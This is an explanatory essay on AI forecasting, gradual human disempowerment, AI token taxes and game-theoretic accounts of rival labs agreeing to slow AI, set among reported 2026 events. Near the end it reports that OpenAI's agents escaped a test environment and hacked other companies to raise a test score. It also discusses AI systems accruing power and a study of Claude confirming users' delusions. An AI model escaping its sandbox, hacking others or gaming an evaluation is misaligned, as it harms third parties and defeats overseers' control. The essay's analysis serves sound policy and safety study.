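Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but came to doubt how much anyone can learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he objects that many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, RAND's experts expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. The experts' answers also changed with the wording. They first expected personality-altering drugs to be in widespread use by 2050, but after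 two rounds of rewording and discussion they said 1983. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely recorded how confident they were, and he finds Mullins's estimate of how well random guessing would do unconvincing.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did indicate their confidence when they published a list in 1967 of 100 technologies that people might have by 2000. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Open Philanthropy reports that Richard Albright later asked eight experts to assess the list, and that about 45% of the forecasts came true. The exact error rate is uncertain because it depends on the experts' judgment, but Kahn and Wiener were clearly too quick to conclude that feasible and useful technologies would be in use by 2000.

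A determinist can reply that fusion power and Moon bases may still arrive. That is a fair defence of the completion conjecture, but it doesn't help anyone predict what AI will do to jobs or governments in the next few decades, because that depends on when technologies arrive.

Forecasts from numerical trends did better in Mullins's sample, but a trend doesn't show when it will end. Fisher and Severini recall in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to the growth of human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth usually levels off, made the opposite mistake. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

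### Futures that can each last

Even a forecaster who knew exactly what was feasible and what people wanted might not be able to predict what would happen, because more than one outcome can be stable. For example, a country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Once nearly everyone keeps to one side, anyone who keeps to the other will soon crash. Either arrangement can last for centuries, so the design of cars and drivers' wish to avoid crashes don't determine which one a country will have. Sweden drove on the left until one morning in September 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right, a change no driver could have made alone.

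Government by AI could have several stable forms too. Suppose two countries use the same systems to draft budgets and assess taxes. One keeps enough skilled officials to check the systems' work. These officials find mistakes, so the public sees a reason to keep paying them. The other country dismisses its officials, and after twenty years nobody has the experience to check the work or train others. Each arrangement helps preserve itself, and both are feasible with the same technology.

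When several outcomes are feasible, something else has to determine which one occurs. It may be an early accident (as in cases of path dependence), competition between countries, or a coordinated choice (as in Sweden). It may also be what people expect, in which case the forecast itself can influence the result.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that failed because of a rumour. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $20 million in cash and has made loans worth $90 million, which would bring in only $60 million if it had to sell them quickly. Its assets total $110 million, so it can pay everyone in the long run. If depositors withdraw up to $40 million now, it can still repay the rest later. But if they all want their money at once, it can raise only $80 million, and those at the back of the queue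 get nothing.

A depositor should leave money in a bank if they expect others to do the same, but hurry to withdraw it if they expect a run. A false rumour that the bank is failing can therefore make it fail. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also thought institutions could break the cycle. Once the government insures deposits, people have little reason to run, even if they hear the rumour.

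A forecast can also be self-defeating. Gordon and Helmer's example was an announcement that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon, which might lead Americans to work harder and win.

Gordon and Helmer also showed that a forecaster can allow for such effects. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that an event happens after a trusted forecaster announces a probability of *x*. The announcement is accurate if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose the event is a disaster that people work harder to prevent the more likely they think it is, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. A forecast of 80% would be wrong because the chance would fall to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would be accurate because the chance would then be 50%.

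A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one right answer. Suppose people ignore any forecast below 40%, and the event then has a 10% chance of happening. If the forecast is 40% or higher, they act on it and the chance rises to 90%. The forecaster could correctly announce either 10% or 90%. Further study of what is feasible would not show which figure to announce, and by choosing one the forecaster helps to decide what happens.

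Fisher and Severini argue that claims about the inevitability of AI can work in this way. They divide the debate about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across many tasks) into "transformationalists", who expect it to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt this. They think the two camps disagree mainly about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology will keep speeding up, and that none of these questions is purely technical. AI has advanced enough since their essay appeared in January 2025 to make the general case for scepticism much weaker, but their argument about belief doesn't depend on the sceptics being right.

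Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe such AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. If a company thinks its rivals will build it anyway, it gains little by holding back, so it invests more. The rivals see the investment and conclude they were right to hurry. They write that if the technology does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

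A rumour alone can start a bank run and destroy the bank, but belief can't produce a capable AI system unless the methods work. RAND's experts believed fusion power was coming, but it did not arrive by the time they expected. Belief can speed up an invention by attracting money, and it probably has more influence on whether governments permit the invention and whether people adopt it. In the four-step example, suppose that talk of inevitability raises the chance of permission from 0.7 to 0.9 and the chance of wide adoption from 0.6 to 0.8. The chance of wide use then rises from 26% to 45%, although the technology is no more feasible or useful than before.

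Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI. Fisher and Severini analyse arguments and don't test whether belief in inevitability changed what any company or government did. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three influential texts for determinism. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superhuman AI will probably wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. In the second, the investor Marc Andreessen predicts abundance if governments leave markets and technology alone. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) argues that research should serve communities and that people can refuse to build harmful systems.

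Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's preferred remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They find similar assumptions in several governments' AI policies but acknowledge they can't show how the assumptions got into those policies. They also chose only one text for each camp, so their reading may not apply to the camp's other members.

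They use "determinism" too broadly when they apply it to MIRI and DAIR, because saying that a disaster will happen unless people act implies that it is not inevitable. Similarly, the scenarios of gradual disempowerment that Jedlička complains about may leave out resistance in order to provoke it. A warning of this kind is an attempt at a self-defeating forecast, one that prevents what it predicts. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes a suitable standard for such cases, which is whether the forecast led to better decisions than people would have made without it. By that standard, a forecast can succeed despite being false, or fail despite being accurate if it persuaded people not to prevent something they could have prevented.

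A forecaster who wants to inform a choice without making it for people can give a separate forecast for each option. RAND's weapons panel did this when it gave one date for normal funding and another for a crash programme. For AI, a forecaster could estimate what would happen if companies and governments continued as they are, and what would happen if they agreed to slow down or to keep certain decisions for humans.

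## What happens to human influence when AI systems do most of the work?

If companies and governments keep handing work to AI systems whenever it saves money or brings an advantage, people could lose most of their influence over society even if every system did what its owner asked. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made this argument in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies, governments and customers can bring about gradual disempowerment by following ordinary incentives, whereas most earlier writing about AI catastrophe described a sudden takeover by systems that deceive their makers.

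### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments, for all their failures, give people much of what they want. People get some of this by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also have a reason to serve people because they need them. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on conscripts has a reason not to enrage their families. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

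In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of the income. Most people spend what they earn, so the economy largely consists of people making things for one another. If AI systems did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled them. Strikes would lose their force because employers could carry on without the strikers. An industry that people refused to work in on moral grounds could use AI systems instead.

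The shift to AI could start before the systems are ready. A student who expects AI to do accountancy in ten years has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train her. There will then be fewer good accountants, which makes the AI more attractive.

People might lose economic influence without feeling any poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people's purchases account for 70 of it. If output grows to 1,000 and people's purchases double to 140, they can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy falls from 70% to 14%. The other 860 might go on data centres, robots and other things AI-run companies buy from one another. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". They use "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

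Until now, culture has also depended on living people to hold beliefs and pass them on. Harmful beliefs can still spread widely, but a sect that forbade its members to eat would not last long. AI systems can already write songs, essays and propaganda. If they also did most of the reading and recommending, an idea could spread because AI systems handle it easily, even if it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak evidence for the cultural argument, the most speculative part of the case, because Sydney spread mostly through human curiosity and companies now suppress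 the behaviour.

The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to enforce a cruel rule. An automated army would remove soldiers' chance to refuse, and automated surveillance could detect a protest movement while it was still small. Elections might continue, but legislators might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and would then have little real authority.

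### Why the losses could spread and last

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem of people's lost influence elsewhere. If people lose their wages, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on these payments, which the government could threaten to withhold, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Giving voters more direct power would help less if AI-made persuasion had shaped what they wanted.

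In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says that specialists are especially likely to miss this. An economist may expect the state to solve the economic problem, while a political scientist may expect public opinion to keep the state in check. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but it relies on an institution that also depends less and less on people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would happen. To regain influence, people might strike, withhold taxes, persuade soldiers to stand aside or run the offices themselves, but each of these works only if people are still needed or still able to do the job.

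*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies may save money by no longer hiring the junior staff who would have become their experts. People could then lose the ability to do the work. Lost skills alone would not make disempowerment permanent, because people could relearn them within a generation. But they could take the work back only if whoever controlled the AI systems let them.

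People could therefore agree on a coordinated choice and still be unable to carry it out. Parliament could limit factory hours in the 1840s because it had inspectors who could enter a mill and courts that could fine its owner. Suppose a large majority today wanted to keep certain decisions for humans. If regulators had to rely on AI systems to learn what companies were doing, and the companies needed nobody's labour, the majority might have no way to enforce its wishes. People have the most power to make such an agreement while their labour is still needed, but they also have the least reason to feel threatened then.

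### Do institutions neglect people they don't need?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who are no longer needed will be ignored. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work and would be little use in a war, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, accepts that AI systems may control much of the economy. It similarly expects the main safeguards to be political, because it expects people to keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

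Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among people who are still needed, many of whom are their children or expect to grow old themselves. No government has yet had voters it didn't need at all, so nobody knows how one would treat them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects instead that the argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough for the feedback between them to work. If they don't, people have less to lose, but proposals that rely on those institutions to fix the problem are also less credible.

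Power might also end up with a few people rather than AI systems. For example, a president with an obedient automated army would no longer need soldiers' consent. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger and argue that AI systems could also come to hold much of the power. The two outcomes might feel much the same to everyone outside the president's circle.

### The comparison with oil states

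Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for governments funded largely by payments for a natural resource, such as oil, instead of taxes. A ruler with enough oil money doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government funded by AI profits would resemble a rentier state, but they offer the comparison as an illustration and do not test it.

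Research on oil and democracy gives the comparison only partial support. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that bad government might cause the dependence, since a badly run country may fail to develop other industries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil had hindered democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took control of profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the profits go to the government or to foreign companies.

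Norway is the best-known exception. Universal suffrage was more than fifty years old there when prospectors found a large oil field in 1969. The government invests its oil income abroad through a fund, and since 2001 a rule has normally limited spending from the fund to its expected return. Norwegians still pay high taxes, which cover most public spending, whereas in Kuwait oil provides roughly nine-tenths of government revenue. Norway shows that an established democracy can avoid becoming a rentier state, but not what would happen if it became one. Botswana, which relies heavily on diamonds found in quantity just after independence, comes closer to showing this. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years.

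Kuwait's citizens can live comfortably on income they don't produce and still have little control over who governs them, a situation closer to relative disempowerment than to poverty. They receive free health care, housing support and usually a government job, while foreigners who can't vote do most of the work in private companies. The elected parliament was unusually powerful for the Gulf until the emir suspended it in 2024.

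Even oil states need some of their people. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped the country's exports. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy collapsed. A government whose oil wells and army ran on AI would not have depended on those workers or soldiers. In Norway, oil money replaced only part of the tax revenue, and the state still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials. Norway's record suggests that strong democratic institutions help if they are in place before the oil money arrives, but AI would test them much more severely than oil did.

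### What people hand over to AI assistants

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment in individuals by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot would count as severe.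 The researchers also found users who had Claude write message after message to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of moral judgments or personal decisions was rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. The last figure relies on evidence such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, so it misses users who never came back to report a problem.

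These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The rates are also uncertain, because the grading model could often have mistaken moderate cases for severe ones. It came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes would change their estimated rate substantially.

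Users rated the worrying conversations higher than average. If people like an assistant that decides for them, companies that compete for customers have little reason to build a different kind. Among rated conversations, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave ratings might explain this.

Other Anthropic data show how much work people delegate. In September 2025 the company reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface involved automation, compared with about half of use on its website. The *Anthropic Economic Index Report* found that users handed over a complete task in 39% of conversations, up from 27%.

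Delegation has not risen steadily since then. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, people worked together with Claude in 53% of website conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November. Automation through the programming interface fell sharply because Anthropic changed how it classified workflows. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report*, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, almost the same share as in the previous report. A task can count towards this figure even if most workers still do it themselves.

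Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that in an Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users, about half thought AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. Another 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of their work within a year. Claude users are probably keener on AI than other workers, and people may still do tasks that AI could handle.

None of these figures measures how much influence people have over society. Someone could hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values in every conversation while living under a government that ignored them. A company could automate 90% of its tasks and still have people make its important decisions, or it could automate only hiring and lose control of who works there. Kulveit and colleagues propose more informative measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money they spend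 without supervision.

### Can people keep control without working?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, and that only severe limits on competition could keep their labour important. But people's values could still direct the work. Each person might have AI systems that earned money and provided protection on their behalf, and could spend the money on whatever they cared about. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, and warns that some good values may compete badly even if AI systems serve them faithfully.

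His distinction reveals a gap in the argument for gradual disempowerment. People gain influence by doing necessary work, but also by owning or commanding whoever does it. People who live on dividends already have influence through ownership.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital would not be enough to preserve human influence. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, even though factories and railways needed a great deal of capital. The most valuable capital had changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms in which the aristocrats had not invested. Owners also cannot charge every new business exactly what their capital is worth to it, so some of the gains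 go to others.

A lasting difference in growth matters much more than a small difference in starting position. Suppose people own capital worth 100 that grows 5% a year, and AI systems with no human owner hold capital worth 1 that grows 20% a year.

| Year | People's capital | AI systems' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 265 | 38 | 87% |
| 35 | 552 | 591 | 48% |
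| 45 | 899 | 3,657 | 20% |

After 45 years people are nine times as rich as at the start, but own only a fifth of the capital.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the opposite view. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, all capital should earn the same return. The amounts in both columns of the table would then grow at the same rate, and people's share would stay at 99%.

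The two views differ over who would own the fastest-growing businesses. The factory owners who overtook the aristocracy were separate people pursuing their own fortunes. One reader replied to Millidge that AI systems that truly served their owners would be like industrialists and workers devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems can hold property or pursue their own aims. Ordinary legal reform could allow this, since *How to Count AIs* proposes corporations for AI agents and accepts that they would accumulate resources. It defends this by arguing that the state could tax them and give the money to people who lost their jobs.

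Ownership also gives people only limited control. Most people own little capital, so it would protect them only if somebody gave them a share. And an owner may find it too costly to overrule the systems that manage the property. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its own *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a board that rejects its AI's advice, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board can still overrule the AI, but each time it does, it loses money and risks being replaced by a more compliant board.

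### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that people would not be as passive as these scenarios imply. He wants forecasters to study the social processes that could divert AI from its expected path, and to describe several possible futures instead of one smooth decline.

Organised opposition is the most important of these processes. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already protested against AI with hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than earlier workers did. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry,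 and radicals who have lost their work or autonomy to AI.

Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so neither is likely to adopt AI as the United States does. Within each country, he expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and others to resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. He cites an experiment in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Such attachment could lead people to support AI as well as depend on it.

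Forecasters use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. Jedlička adds the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or delay alone would not qualify. A social singularity could happen before the technological one and even prevent it, in which case the forecast would have been self-defeating.

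The best reply is that people need leverage to oppose a technology, and they would lose it if AI replaced them. The Luddites could not withhold anything their employers badly needed. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. The Hollywood writers, by contrast, stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI, because the studios still needed writers. If AI had already been able to write the scripts as well and as cheaply, the studios could have waited for the strikers to run out of money. Jedlička's examples of successful resistance therefore support the view that people have power when others depend on them.

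Differences between countries would help preserve human influence only if the more cautious countries could hold out against the others. A region that kept people in charge would disprove the prediction that disempowerment will be global, but it might grow more slowly than its rivals. Conflict could even speed up disempowerment, since a government that feared an uprising would have a strong reason to automate its police.

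Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. He also notes that a very advanced AI might be able to foresee unrest. A late uprising would face the automated security forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička's critique still gives good reason to doubt that people would drift into disempowerment without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they say far more about the pressures against resistance than about how it might succeed. Opposition is most likely to change the outcome if it becomes strong while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička doesn't estimate when opposition will become strong, and argues that such upheavals are hard to predict.

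### Token taxes and other remedies

Governments could prepare by taxing AI before it replaces much of the income they now tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already charge many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would go to the country where the customer was, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

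The government would need to know how many tokens each company had sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would charge a standard amount based on typical use, much as Norway uses standard prices to stop oil companies from under-reporting their earnings. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two methods, so enforcement would currently depend on these audits, the most intrusive of the three. Companies could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own machines.

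The proposal has two further weaknesses. First, it taxes only final consumption, which exempts the AI services that businesses buy to produce something else. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would generally pay nothing, so the tax would do little about the dilemma in which firms automate too much because their rivals bear part of the cost. Second, the tax is a percentage of the price, so revenue could fall as models became more efficient, although Irwin and colleagues claim it would hold steady because an answer would still contain the same number of tokens. If the price of an answer fell from $1 to 50 cents, the tax on it would fall from 10 cents to 5. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

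Even a well-designed token tax would not solve the political problem that Kulveit and colleagues identify. It would give people an income but make the government depend on AI companies for revenue, as rentier states depend on oil. The effect on people would depend largely on whether they had a secure right to the money. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Passing it early is sensible, but a later government could still repeal the tax.

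Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measures such as laws that reserve critical decisions for people, rules that keep AI-written laws understandable, and AI delegates that would represent individuals. The delegates would put Carlsmith's picture into practice if they faithfully served the people they represented. Reserving decisions for people would preserve human skills and authority more directly, but society would give up more by doing so as AI improves.

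In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated a society with and without procedures for challenging AI decisions and rules that direct attention to important problems. People's capacity to govern decayed beyond recovery in 25 to 35 years with these safeguards and in 15 to 20 years without them. These figures follow from assumptions about how fast that capacity decays, so they illustrate the worry but are not evidence for it.

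Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because costly limits tempt companies to evade them. If only some countries accepted the cost, the countries where people had the least influence could end up with the strongest economies. The United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues think a token tax would probably need a coalition of countries large enough to withstand similar threats.

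## Can rival companies and states agree to slow AI down?

Unlike a tax on AI tokens, which risks a trade dispute, slowing AI development could leave a country behind a rival in almost everything AI can do. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to include the companies and states that compete hardest. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly asked for such an agreement. Their campaign directly tests coordinated choice, because all of these companies are still competing even though they say they would prefer a slower race.

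### When is it worth slowing down?

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, counting both its own safety and its position relative to the other. The other rival has the same preferences.

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This one slows | 4 | 0 |
| This one races | 3 | 2 |

Each rival does best if both slow down, because it values a lower risk of disaster more than a lead, and does worst if it slows down alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a rival if the other side also slows down and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 if the other side slows down and 2 if it races. If the other side slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is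 worth 2 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

Two rivals who each see a 60% chance that the other will slow down will therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. Inspections, or anything else that made them more confident in each other, could change their choices without fines or threats. This confidence is harder to achieve in a larger group. If a single racer spoils the result for everyone, and each of four competitors is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low for a fifth company to join them.

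Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate a market or another country. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a side that is certain its rival will slow down does better by racing, so this is a social dilemma like that of the ten firms that all automate.

Slowing is then worthwhile only if the agreement is enforced. If *d* is the chance of detecting a cheat and *F* is the penalty, racing alone is worth 5 − *dF* on average, so an agreement can hold only if *dF* is at least 1. A penalty of 1.2 would be enough with a 90% chance of detection, but with a 10% chance it would have to be 10, twice the value of winning.

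If the expected penalty is exactly 1, racing alone is worth 4, the same as slowing together, so a country would slow down only if it were certain that its rival would too. (This assumes that a country is penalized for cheating only if the other side kept its word, since two cheating countries are unlikely to punish each other.) An expected penalty of 2 restores the original game and its two-thirds threshold, and an expected penalty of 3 lowers the threshold to one-half.

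Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to think their position is less harsh than that. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him as writing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. Both descriptions could be right, because the value of racing alone depends on how much the others slow down. A rival gains little from a company's two-month pause but could gain a decisive lead from a five-year one.

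### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

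The letter's signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to be ready in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories in early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it hoped to contribute to this work.

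Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

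Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's essay and linked it to his own plan for a standards body that would test the most advanced models.

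The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day that proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

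In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

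Outsiders can't check this delay, since they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection but accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. It exempted safety research, and it decides for itself which research counts.

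The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company could stop all work for six weeks a year and still progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A company can evidently slow down a little on its own without much harm, but this is weak evidence about how much harm a longer delay would do.

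### Could the leading companies slow down alone?

In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow AI down. He argued that their companies have a duopoly on the most advanced AI, so they can do this without a new law or an exemption from competition law. If they refused to act until they got the rules they wanted, he wrote, it would look like blackmail (post reproduced in Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

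Sacks is right that they could start immediately. But followers limit how much time the leaders can gain. Suppose the leaders are nine months ahead and cut their pace by half, while everyone else continues at full speed. The followers catch up after 18 months. In that time the leaders make nine months' worth of progress, so the most advanced model in the world is only nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. Whatever pace the leaders choose, they can't delay a dangerous capability by more than their lead. By Amodei's estimate of the lead over China, a slowdown limited to democratic countries would therefore gain 6 to 12 months at most, less than the year or two he hopes for.

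The followers might also slow down when the leaders do, because some of them train their models on the outputs of more advanced ones, a method called distillation. This could prolong the delay, but nobody outside these companies knows how much they depend on distillation.

Sacks also calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. He argues that large companies can afford audits and evaluators, while businesses that build small custom models can't. A $20 million audit, for example, is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator.

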